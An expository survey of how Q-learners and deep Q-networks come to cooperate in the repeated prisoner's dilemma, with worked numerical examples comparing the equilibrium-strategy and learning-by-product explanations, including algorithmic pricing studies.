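# Deep Q-learning in repeated social dilemmas: convergence, exploration and the stability of learned strategies

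## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, Q-learning and deep Q-networks

In a social dilemma, the choice that is best for each participant differs from the choice that is best for the group. For example, two petrol stations on the same road both earn more if both keep their prices high, but each earns still more by undercutting the other. Game theorists model such situations as small games with a table of payoffs, and the best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma.

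Since the 1990s researchers have also let learning programs play these games against each other, often for millions of rounds. Most use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, or deep Q-learning, in which a neural network makes the estimates. The programs sometimes end up cooperating, even though nobody instructs them to and they cannot exchange messages. This became a more practical concern when Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) simulated markets in which Q-learners set the prices. Prices often settled above the competitive level, and when one seller undercut the other, prices fell for a while and then climbed back. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) builds on those findings by studying the prisoner's dilemma, where it is easier to see what the programs have learned. Researchers still disagree about why the cooperation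 arises and whether it lasts, and much of the disagreement is about details of the game and the learning rule.

### The game and its repetition

Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Four payoffs define the game: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Kasberger and colleagues set T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 and try three values of R, including 40. With R = 40, a defector gets 50 instead of 40 if the other player cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who meet once and think it through get 25 each, though mutual cooperation would have given them 40 each. Researchers usually also require that 2R > T + S, so that taking turns exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation.

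Other social dilemmas change the order of the payoffs. In a stag hunt, R exceeds T, so cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. In chicken, or snowdrift, S exceeds P, so mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. The borders between these games matter for learning programs because the programs work with estimates of payoffs. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) found that when R is close to T in a prisoner's dilemma, their programs spend time on strategies that would be stable only in a stag hunt.

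Repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma because a player can make tomorrow's action depend on what happened today. Let γ, the discount factor, be the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now (economists usually write δ). In laboratory experiments γ is the probability that the game continues for another round. Suppose that both players follow grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating collects R every round, worth R/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P ever after, worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

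γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold is 10/25, or 0.4, for R = 40, 0.72 for R = 32 and 0.08 for R = 48. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the same condition with payoffs rescaled so that T is 1 and P is 0, so it becomes R ≥ 1 − γ. Of the twelve combinations of R and γ that Kasberger and colleagues study, only R = 32 with γ = 0.5 rules out this kind of cooperation.

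Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at any γ, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Game theory therefore does not determine which outcome two players will reach, and for learning programs the outcome depends on how they learn.

### Strategies with a memory of one round

In most of the research, each player remembers only the previous round, so there are four possible states, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action written first. A memory-one strategy assigns an action to each state, which makes 16 strategies and 256 pairs of them. The table lists the strategies that come up most often. Its last column shows what happens when both players use the strategy and one of them defects once by accident.

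| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Two copies after one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | They were defecting already |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | Cooperation resumes at once |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | Mutual defection from then on |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | C | D | D | C | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation |
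| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | The players take turns defecting on each other |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | They alternate between CC and DD in any case |

Kasberger and colleagues call lose-shift win-shift-lose-shift, Meylahn and Schäfer call it anti-grim trigger, and Schaefer lists a pair of lose-shift players as "oscillate". Two such players cooperate in half of all rounds, so an average cooperation rate of 50% can come from a very regular pattern.

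Tit-for-tat is the most famous strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and is common among human players. It is generally not an equilibrium for both players to use it, but it can be one for both to use always defect, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift.

### Q-learning

A tabular Q-learner with a memory of one round stores eight Q-values, one for each pair of state and action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the learner's current estimate of the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. The greedy action in a state is the one with the higher Q-value, and the greedy actions in all four states make up one of the 16 strategies.

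After each round the learner knows the state s it was in, the action a it took, the payoff r and the new state s′. It then changes one number:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the two actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is a new estimate of the action's value, which combines the payoff just received with the highest value available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

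Take the payoffs above with R = 40, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.15. Suppose that the last round was CC, that Q(CC, C) is 400 (the exact value of cooperating forever, 40/0.1) and that Q(CC, D) is 420. The greedy action is to defect. The learner defects, the other player cooperates, and the learner receives 50, the highest payoff in the game. The new state is DC. Suppose that the best Q-value there is 250, the value of mutual defection forever, which is right if the other player follows grim trigger. The bracket equals 50 + 0.9 × 250 = 275, and the update gives

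0.85 × 420 + 0.15 × 275 = 398.25.

Defection earned the highest possible payoff in this round, but its estimated value still fell because the update also includes the low value of the state that followed. The estimate is now below 400, so the greedy action after CC is to cooperate. If the learner was also defecting in the other states, this one round has changed its strategy from always defect to grim trigger.

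The other seven Q-values are unchanged. Q(CC, C) stays at 400 until the learner next cooperates after mutual cooperation, however much the other player's behaviour changes in the meantime. The estimate for a rarely used action can therefore be badly out of date, and some explanations of cooperation depend on this.

Papers differ in small ways that affect how to read their numbers. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply payoffs by 1 − γ, which keeps every Q-value between S and T and would turn the 400 above into 40. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) uses Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with an average over possible actions, weighted by how likely the learner is to take each one, including at random.

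### Exploration, and two meanings of ε

A learner that always takes the greedy action may never find out that another one is better. The usual remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the learner takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws an action uniformly at random. With two actions, the random draw picks the greedy action half the time, so the learner takes the non-greedy one with probability ε/2.

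Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define ε differently, as the probability of choosing the non-greedy action, so ε = 1/2 means fully random play. Their values need doubling for comparison with those of Meylahn and Schäfer, Barfuss and Meylahn or Kasberger and colleagues. For example, an ε of 0.1 in their paper is an ε of 0.2 in the others.

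Exploration also affects the game, because the other player reacts to each random move. For example, two grim-trigger players with ε = 0.1 in the common definition leave mutual cooperation whenever either one defects by chance, which has a probability of 9.75% per round. They return only when both cooperate by chance in the same round, which has a probability of 0.25%.

Designers can hold ε constant, lower it to a floor or let it decay toward zero. Kasberger and colleagues let it decay toward zero by setting ε to e^(−βt) in round t, where β is a small constant.

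### From a table to a deep Q-network

A Q-learner that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma stores eight values in a table with four rows. Remembering three rounds takes 64 rows, and a learner that sees a video screen would need more rows than any computer could store. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), that learned to play seven Atari games from raw pixels.

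The network takes a description of the state as input and returns one Q-value for each action. For the prisoner's dilemma it can be tiny, with two inputs for the players' last actions, a layer of hidden units and two outputs. Bertrand and colleagues use a network with two layers of weights. Because all the Q-values come from the same set of weights, θ, adjusting θ to correct the value of defecting after CC will usually shift the estimates for the other states too, whereas a table update changes only one cell.

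Training works through a loss, a measure of error that the program tries to shrink. For one round of play the loss is the squared gap between a target y and the network's current estimate:

loss = (y − Q(s, a; θ))², with y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ)

In the worked example y is 275 and the estimate is 420, so the gap is −145. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The estimate in the table moved 15% of the way to the target, but how far the network's estimate moves depends on the learning rate and on how strongly each weight influences that output.

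Two additions keep this process from diverging. One is the replay buffer, which stores past rounds as (s, a, r, s′). After each round the program adds the newest entry, discards the oldest if the buffer is full, and trains on a small random sample from the whole buffer. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames of play and drew 32 entries at a time. They argued that the buffer lets each experience serve for many updates, that random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive entries, and that the buffer dampens a feedback loop in which the network's current behaviour determines what data it trains on next. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players stuck in mutual defection would generate almost nothing but DD rounds. The buffer would still hold older and more varied play, though that play may reflect a strategy the other player has since dropped.

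The other addition is the target network. In ordinary supervised learning the correct answers are fixed before training begins, but in the formula above the target y depends on θ, so every update to the network also changes the target. The 2013 algorithm worked this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the later and now standard version, in which the program computes y from a second copy of the network with weights θ⁻. The program holds θ⁻ fixed for a set number of steps τ and then replaces it with the current weights, so the rule for computing y changes only once every τ steps.

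### What a second learner breaks

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that tabular Q-learning converges to the correct Q-values for a single learner under certain conditions. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rate must shrink over time, slowly enough that learning never stalls but fast enough that the noise averages out. The environment must be a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function gives the fixed probability of each next state for each state and action.

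An opponent with a fixed strategy satisfies that last condition, since it is effectively part of the environment. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) points out that Q-learning would converge on a best reply to such an opponent. An opponent that is itself learning violates the condition. Suppose both players use ε = 0.1 and our learner cooperates after CC. The next state is CC again if the other player also cooperates, which happens with probability 0.95 as long as cooperation is that player's greedy action. Then one update switches the other player's greedy action to defection, the reverse of the change in the worked example. The probability drops to 0.05, and our learner's expected payoff from cooperating drops from 38.6 to 13.4. The update has changed the transition function our learner faces, even though the rules of the game are the same.

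This is called non-stationarity, and it can change the correct Q-values a lot. Without exploration, the true value of defecting after CC in the example is 275 against grim trigger, 396.5 against win-stay, lose-shift and 500 against a player who always cooperates. Defecting beats cooperating only in the last case. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning methods into five levels by how they handle non-stationarity, from ignoring it, as ordinary Q-learners do, to modelling the other player's reasoning.

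The other conditions often fail too. Many studies hold α constant so that the learner can keep adapting, but in a noisy environment the Q-values then keep fluctuating even for a single learner. An exploration rate that decays as e^(−βt) produces only about 1/β random draws over an unlimited run, so some actions may get only a few trials. No comparable theorem covers DQNs, and Mnih and colleagues noted that combining Q-learning with nonlinear networks can make the estimates diverge. Two learners may still settle, but the single-learner theorem does not establish whether they will, so researchers have to rely on simulations or on new proofs for narrower cases.

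Two independent learners have separate Q-functions, and each treats the other as part of the environment. Self-play, as Bertrand and colleagues define it, is a narrower case in which both players choose their actions from one shared Q-table, each reading the last round from its own side. The players therefore always have the same strategy, which leaves 16 possible strategy pairs instead of 256, and neither can change strategy without the other. This makes proofs easier. Some authors use the term more loosely. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) describes pricing programs that learn "through self-play", although each firm runs an independent algorithm.

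### What "converged" means

Papers may use "convergence" in different senses. In the strictest sense, the Q-values themselves stop changing. Bertrand and colleagues prove a result of this kind for self-play without exploration. Once both players follow win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate, only Q(CC, C) still changes, and each round multiplies its distance from the final value by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.15 and γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.985, so the distance halves about every 46 rounds.

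Convergence can also mean, more weakly, that the greedy actions stop changing, even if the Q-values still drift. Kasberger and colleagues end training when neither learner has changed its greedy action in any state for 100 million rounds, or after a total of one billion rounds. They then turn learning off and run the fixed policies for 1,000 rounds. When ε falls to zero, this stopping rule does not distinguish learners that have found good replies to each other from learners that have merely stopped exploring.

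Learners with a constant ε may never pass either test. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure occupation time, the fraction of rounds during which the learners hold a given pair of strategies. They start ten runs from very different Q-values and continue each for 200 million rounds. If the occupation times of the five main pairs differ by less than 0.05 across all ten runs, they count the process as settled. At that point the long-run shares have stopped changing, though the learners may still be switching strategies.

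### Three explanations of cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues, like Calvano and colleagues before them, argue that Q-learners can learn real equilibrium strategies, in which each player cooperates because the other would punish defection. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute cooperation to how the algorithms explore and update, which they say links the errors in the learners' estimates and can lead even learners without memory to cooperate with each other for periods. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that learners that keep exploring never settle on one strategy, and that they cooperate much of the time when the cooperative pair of strategies is harder to disrupt than mutual defection.

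## The view that Q-learners acquire equilibrium strategies

If two Q-learners cooperate because each would punish a defection, cooperation is in each learner's own interest, and a firm would have no reason to switch off a pricing program that had learned to cooperate this way. But learners could also cooperate by mistake, because they never learned that defecting would earn them more. Average payoffs look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to check what the learners do after a defection. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did this with simulated sellers in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and their results made the equilibrium view prominent.

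### The pricing experiments

In the main version of the experiment, two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Each firm's Q-learner chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price (the equilibrium if the firms meet only once) to just above the monopoly price (which maximises their joint profit). The learner's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 possible states with 15 actions in each, giving 3,375 Q-values to estimate.

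Calvano and colleagues let exploration decay towards zero and tried a grid of 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed of that decay, running 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither learner's greedy action had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, but slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the grid.

They measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0% if firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. The profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole grid. It was 85% in the settings they studied most closely, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

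To find out what was keeping prices high, they took the learners' final strategies and forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn the most against the rival's current price. Both firms then returned to their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and the firm that had deviated also kept its price low at first. In most cases, prices had returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable for the deviating firm in more than 95% of cases.

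The rival's response depended little on the size of the cut. Where both firms had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, after small and large cuts alike. After a small cut, both firms therefore priced lower in the next period than the deviating firm had in the first. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would produce this further drop, but a mechanical drift back to the resting point would not.

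Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that punishment needs. When they lowered γ to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse price grid. Learners with no memory, which cannot react to a price cut, also earned only a little more than the competitive profit. However, as γ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly again, which the equilibrium view does not predict. They think this happens because γ also affects how fast the estimates change.

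The learned strategies were close to an equilibrium but often not exactly one. In the settings the study examined most closely, both firms were playing a best reply along the path of actual prices in about half the sessions, and the average loss from not playing one was only 0.2%. Subgame perfection, a stricter form of equilibrium, requires a best reply in every state, including states the firms never reach. The learners very rarely achieved it, and their average loss across all 225 states was 1.8%. An outside opponent could therefore gain very little by exploiting these programs once they had finished learning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had simply failed to optimise.

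Grim trigger, the textbook strategy for sustaining collusion, never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that exploration would eventually set off the punishment and trap both firms in it. The firms instead learned strategies that restart cooperation, and in 92% of sessions they returned to their long-run prices from every possible starting state.

### Which strategies are best replies to themselves

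With 15 prices there are far too many strategies to check, but the prisoner's dilemma with a one-round memory has only 16. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked them all. For each strategy, they assumed that the other player always uses it and solved for the correct Q-values against that player. If acting greedily on those Q-values gives the same strategy, it is a symmetric fixed point. Two learners who both use it and have the correct Q-values have no reason to change strategy. Only always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are fixed points over a range of discount factors.

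Always defect is a fixed point at any γ, since a player who expects defection does better to take P than S.

Against grim trigger, defecting is also the best reply in every state except CC, because the other player will defect from then on. After CC, cooperating is better if γ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), the threshold from the introduction.

Now take a player who faces win-stay, lose-shift, and suppose that the players' last actions matched, so the other player is about to cooperate. Cooperating now and later is worth R in every round. Defecting gives T now, but the actions no longer match, so the other player defects in the next round. The best reply to that is to defect too, which gives P and makes the actions match again, and cooperation then resumes. The two options differ only in the first two rounds, so cooperating is better when

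R + γR > T + γP, or γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

If the last actions differed, the other player is about to defect. Defecting then pays P instead of S and also brings cooperation back one round sooner, so it is always better. The inequality above is therefore the only condition.

The condition for win-stay, lose-shift is stricter than the condition for grim trigger because the punishment lasts only one round. Take the common textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S. A player who defects against win-stay, lose-shift gets 5 and then 1, while a player who cooperates gets 3 and then 3. Both total 6, but the defector gets the larger payoff first, so defection is better for any γ below 1. Grim trigger still sustains cooperation for any γ above 0.5. Lowering T from 5 to 4 reduces the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift from 1 to 0.5.

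| T, R, P, S | Grim trigger needs γ above | Win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 (impossible) |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 50, 40, 25, 12 (Kasberger and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 50, 32, 25, 12 (Kasberger and colleagues) | 0.72 | 2.57 (impossible) |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 (Bertrand and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.13 |

In games where only grim trigger is available, two learners that keep exploring will have difficulty sustaining cooperation, even though a cooperative equilibrium exists. A study that uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and finds little cooperation is therefore weak evidence against cooperation among Q-learners in general.

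Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. A tit-for-tat player will cooperate with you after both CC and CD, because you cooperated in both. Its later moves depend only on what you do from now on, so the two states offer you the same choice with the same consequences, and the same action must be best in both. But tit-for-tat itself cooperates after CC and defects after CD, so it can be a best reply to itself only if the two actions are equally good. Usui and Ueda find that this requires both T + S = R + P and γ = (T − R)/(R − S). The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 meet both conditions only at γ = 1/3.

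Learning could stop at a fixed point, but a Q-learner may struggle to reach it even when its opponent's strategy is fixed. Usui and Ueda ran a Q-learner against a fixed grim-trigger player with γ = 0.2, which is too low for cooperation to be the best reply. The learner should have ended with always defect but ended with grim trigger. After the learner's first defection, the grim-trigger player never cooperated again, so the learner updated the value of defecting after CC only once. When Usui and Ueda gave the grim-trigger player a 1% chance of error, CC came up often enough for the learner to find always defect. They also had their players learn in turns, each facing a fixed opponent, so their analysis does not show where two players who learn at the same time will end up.

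### The path from defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners can move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. Their proof covers self-play between players who initially defect in every state and whose last round was DD. In the version without exploration, the players always choose the same action because they start in the same state and share one Q-table, so only the states CC and DD occur.

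Take the payoffs from their experiments, 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, with γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1. Mutual defection forever is worth 2/0.4 = 5, and mutual cooperation forever is worth 3.6/0.4 = 9. Suppose that the table starts with these values:

| State | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| After DD | 6 | 7 |
| After CC | 8 | 9 |

Both players defect after DD, and each round closes 4% of the gap between the estimated value of defecting there and its true value of 5. The estimated value of cooperating after DD stays at 6 because neither player tries it. After 17 rounds, the estimate for defecting drops just below 6, and both players switch to cooperating after DD. They still defect after CC, so their strategy is now lose-shift.

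The players now alternate. After DD both cooperate and get 3.6, and after CC both defect and get 2. The value of defecting after CC started at 9 and falls with each visit, because defecting now leads to mutual defection. If the alternation continued, this value would settle at 6.5. But after eight more rounds it has fallen to 7.97, below the value of cooperating after CC, which is still 8. The players now cooperate after CC as well, which makes their strategy win-stay, lose-shift.

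From then on they cooperate in every round, and the value of cooperating after CC rises from 8 towards 9. It never falls back to 7.97, so the strategy is permanent.

Lose-shift can only be a transitional strategy because it is not a fixed point. Against a lose-shift player, defecting after DD earns T instead of R, and mutual defection follows in the next round either way.

The starting values decide whether the players complete this path. If the value of cooperating after DD starts below 5, the value of defecting never falls far enough and the players defect forever. If the value of cooperating after CC starts below 6.5, they can get stuck alternating. If it starts above 9, it will fall once they begin cooperating, and it may drop below the value of defecting. Bertrand and colleagues therefore require

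P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ),

and also that Q(DD, D) starts below Q(CC, C). In the example the first condition reads 5 < 6 < 6.5 < 8 < 9. They call such starting values optimistic. The values are optimistic compared with what mutual defectors earn, but Q(CC, C) must still start below the true value of permanent cooperation.

The time the players need is of order 1/α, so halving α would double it. The first phase takes roughly the logarithm of the factor by which the gap has to shrink, divided by α(1 − γ). Here the gap between 7 and 5 has to halve, which takes ln 2/0.04, or about 17 rounds. Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods in the pricing experiments, but the players here have only eight values to learn and start from favourable ones.

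### Adding exploration

Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to ε-greedy learners by showing that exploration is unlikely to push the players off this path. They show that the chance that at most k of the first N rounds contain a random deviation is at least 1 − 2^N(2ε)^(k+1), where ε is the probability of the non-greedy action. A single update can also move a Q-value by at most α(T − S)/(1 − γ). When deviations are few and updates are small, the Q-values stay in nearly the same order as without exploration, and the players switch strategies in the same sequence.

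The theorem is slightly weaker than this suggests. For small enough α and ε, the players reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with high probability, in a time of order 1/α. Two lose-shift players cooperate in only half of all rounds. The bounds are also loose. In the worked example, one exploratory update could move a value by 0.5, which is half the initial gap between the values of the two actions after CC, so the guarantee needs an α much smaller than 0.1. In simulations, however, the average of 100 runs stayed close to the path without exploration even with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

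Bertrand and colleagues tried a grid of values for α and ε to see how far this extends. For each pair, they ran 100 simulations of 2,000 iterations from optimistic starting values and counted how many ended in cooperation. Smaller values of either parameter made cooperation more likely, as the theorem predicts. At ε = 0.2 (0.4 in the common definition), no runs ended in cooperation.

They attribute this last result to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being a fixed point, but their own equations do not support that. With exploration the condition becomes

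γ(1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)(R − P) − ε(T − S)] > (1 − ε)(T − R) + ε(P − S).

For their payoffs and γ = 0.6, the left side at ε = 0.2 is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2, so the condition still holds, and it fails only when ε exceeds about 0.25. A more likely explanation is that so much exploration keeps the players from reaching win-stay, lose-shift, or makes them abandon it, even though that strategy would be a best reply to itself.

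### The test with a deep Q-network

A programmer can write any starting values into a table, but a network's first Q-values come from random weights. Bertrand and colleagues suggest getting suitable values from a period of fully random play. Against a random opponent, the correct values are the same in all four states. With the payoffs above, they are 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating, so the learner starts with the strategy of always defecting.

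These values break two of the proof's conditions, because Q(DD, C) is above 6.5 and Q(DD, D) is above Q(CC, C). Yet a pair of tabular learners that starts from them with α = 0.1 and no exploration still reaches win-stay, lose-shift in nine rounds. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the starting values need not be quite as special as the theorem suggests.

The network had a hidden layer of 32 units. It first played 500 iterations against a random player and then against itself, while ε fell from 0.5, which is fully random play, to 0.01. (The list of settings gives 600 iterations and γ = 0.8, while the main text gives 500 and 0.6.) After about 6,000 iterations, the network had learned win-stay, lose-shift.

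The network reached the same strategy as the tabular learners, which is encouraging for the equilibrium view because the proof does not cover neural networks. But the test was small, with five runs of one network in one game. The network first began to cooperate after CD, then after DD and CC, and went back to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000, whereas the tabular learners in the proof without exploration never cooperate after CD. The experiment does not show that the network reached the strategy by the same mechanism.

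### How far the proof supports the view

Bertrand and colleagues say the main limitation of their analysis is that the proofs currently depend on self-play. In the worked example, the players share a table, so after 17 rounds they both switch to cooperating after DD in the same round. If they had separate tables and only one had reached that point, it would cooperate alone and receive 1.8. If it valued the next state at 5, its estimate for cooperating after DD would drop from 6 to 5.88, below its estimate for defecting, and it would go back to defecting. Independent learners have to switch together by chance, or start with estimates that still favour cooperating after a few failed attempts. In simulations, they still cooperate much of the time.

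The proof without exploration also has a gap that matters more for the equilibrium view. None of its conditions on the starting values involve T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. Two players who always choose the same action never receive T, so they never learn what defecting alone would earn. They stop defecting after CC because they have learned that defecting *together* is bad.

Suppose T were 5 instead of 3.8, with everything else in the example unchanged. Win-stay, lose-shift would then be an equilibrium only for γ above 0.875, so it would not be one at 0.6. A player who defected once after CC would get 9.44 in total, compared with 9 from cooperating. Yet the learners would go through the same 25 rounds, learn the same strategy and keep it. Bertrand and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, but nothing in the learning process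 ensures that it is.

Exploration provides a check, because it makes a player occasionally defect on a cooperator and experience the response. In the original game, the correct value of defecting after CC is 8.24, still below 9, so enough exploration would confirm the learner's strategy. The grid experiment is therefore better evidence for the equilibrium view than the theorem without exploration. But its payoffs make the test easy, because defecting on a cooperator earns only 0.2 more than cooperating, while one round of punishment lowers the payoff by 1.6. Cooperation would be an equilibrium for any γ above 0.125, and the experiment used 0.6.

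*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) assumes neither self-play nor optimistic initial Q-values. It studies any number of firms with separate Q-tables that explore for a limited time and then always take the greedy action. It proves that the firms lock in a price above the competitive level with positive probability, even if every Q-value starts at zero. The proof uses one possible history, in which every firm happens to charge the high price in every period of exploration. No firm tries a lower price, so none learns that undercutting would be profitable.

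This makes the result more general but weakens the equilibrium interpretation. Chica and colleagues show that some Q-tables produce grim-trigger strategies, which are an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. Others produce high prices with no punishment for undercutting, so a firm could usually gain by it. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the price the firms lock in depends on what they happened to try while exploring.

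## The view that cooperation is a by-product of how the algorithms explore and update

A Q-learner with no memory of the previous round stores only two numbers in the prisoner's dilemma, the value of cooperating and the value of defecting, and its greedy action does not depend on the other player's last move. A fixed memoryless strategy cannot punish defection, so the only equilibrium between two such strategies is mutual defection. Yet memoryless learners sometimes cooperate for most of a run, so cooperation alone is not evidence of reward and punishment. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017), in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, note that earlier researchers had found such cooperation hard to produce, and build on a condition involving payoffs and learning parameters that makes it easier.

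Banchio and Mantegazza explain how cooperation can arise as a by-product of learning, using a game in which each player has two dollars and can keep them or invest them in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. The payoffs are T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g, so defecting always earns 2 − g more than cooperating. At g = 1.8 the payoffs are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, the same as in the experiments of Bertrand and colleagues.

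In simulations with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the learners settled on mutual defection only when g was low. When g was higher, they switched irregularly between joint cooperation and joint defection, and cooperated much of the time.

### How the learners' errors become linked

A short run of updates shows the mechanism. Suppose g = 1.8, with γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1 as in the earlier example. Permanent mutual cooperation is then worth 9 and permanent mutual defection is worth 5. Two players, Alice and Bob, have been cooperating for some time when Alice defects by chance.

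| Round | Alice, Bob | Alice's value of C | Alice's value of D | Bob's value of C | Bob's value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.00 | 8.95 |
| 1 | D, C | 9.00 | 9.01 | 8.82 | 8.95 |
| 2 | D, D | 9.00 | 8.85 | 8.82 | 8.79 |
| 3 | C, C | 9.00 | 8.85 | 8.83 | 8.79 |

Alice gets 3.8 from her experiment. Adding 0.6 × 9 for future rewards gives a target of 9.2, which lifts her value of defecting just above 9. Bob gets 1.8, so his target is 7.2 and his value of cooperating falls to 8.82. Both players now prefer to defect.

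In round 2 both players defect, and each receives 2. Their values for defecting fall, but their values for cooperating don't change, because a Q-learner updates only the value of the action it took. Cooperating now has the higher value for both players, so both cooperate again in round 3.

Alice's error is her estimate of 9.00 for cooperating in round 2, which is correct only if Bob cooperates, and he was defecting. She would have discovered the error if she had cooperated in that round, but she defected too. When she cooperated again in round 3, so did Bob, and the old estimate was correct again. If Bob had still been defecting in round 3, her estimate for cooperating would have dropped to 8.82, below the 8.85 for defecting, and she would have gone back to defecting.

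Banchio and Mantegazza call this mechanism spontaneous coupling. The players experiment independently, but each player's payoff depends on both actions, so their errors tend to move together. With ε = 0.1, a learner updates its greedy action 19 times as often as the other one. The value of defecting therefore falls quickly during joint defection, while the value of cooperating hardly changes.

To an outside observer, the result can look like a cartel that occasionally breaks down and recovers. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the outcomes are indistinguishable from those of firms that cannot observe each other perfectly and use punishments to keep prices high.

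### The continuous-time equation

To find out where this process leads in general, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random jumps in the Q-values with their average. The approximation improves as updates become smaller and more frequent. The value of action a then changes at the rate

dQ(a)/dt = α · Pr(a) · [average payoff from a + γ · max Q − Q(a)],

where Pr(a) is the probability that the learner takes the action: 1 − ε/2 for the greedy one and ε/2 for the other. While both players prefer to cooperate, this becomes

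dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2) · 2g + (ε/2) · g − (1 − γ)Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2) · [(1 − ε/2)(2 + g) + (ε/2) · 2 + γQ(C) − Q(D)].

At a rest point both rates are zero, so both brackets must be zero. Subtracting one from the other gives Q(D) − Q(C) = 2 − g, which is positive. Both players would then prefer to defect, which contradicts the assumption that they prefer to cooperate, so there is no fully cooperative rest point. For two players who prefer to defect, the subtraction gives the same difference, which is consistent with their preference, so a defecting rest point always exists.

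There can also be a rest point where the two values are equal. When cooperating has the slightly higher value, the players cooperate and occasional experiments raise the value of defecting. When defecting has the higher value, they defect and its value falls. If both movements lead back to the line Q(C) = Q(D), the system slides along that line until it reaches a point where they cancel. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that for players with identical starting values such a point exists if

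ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

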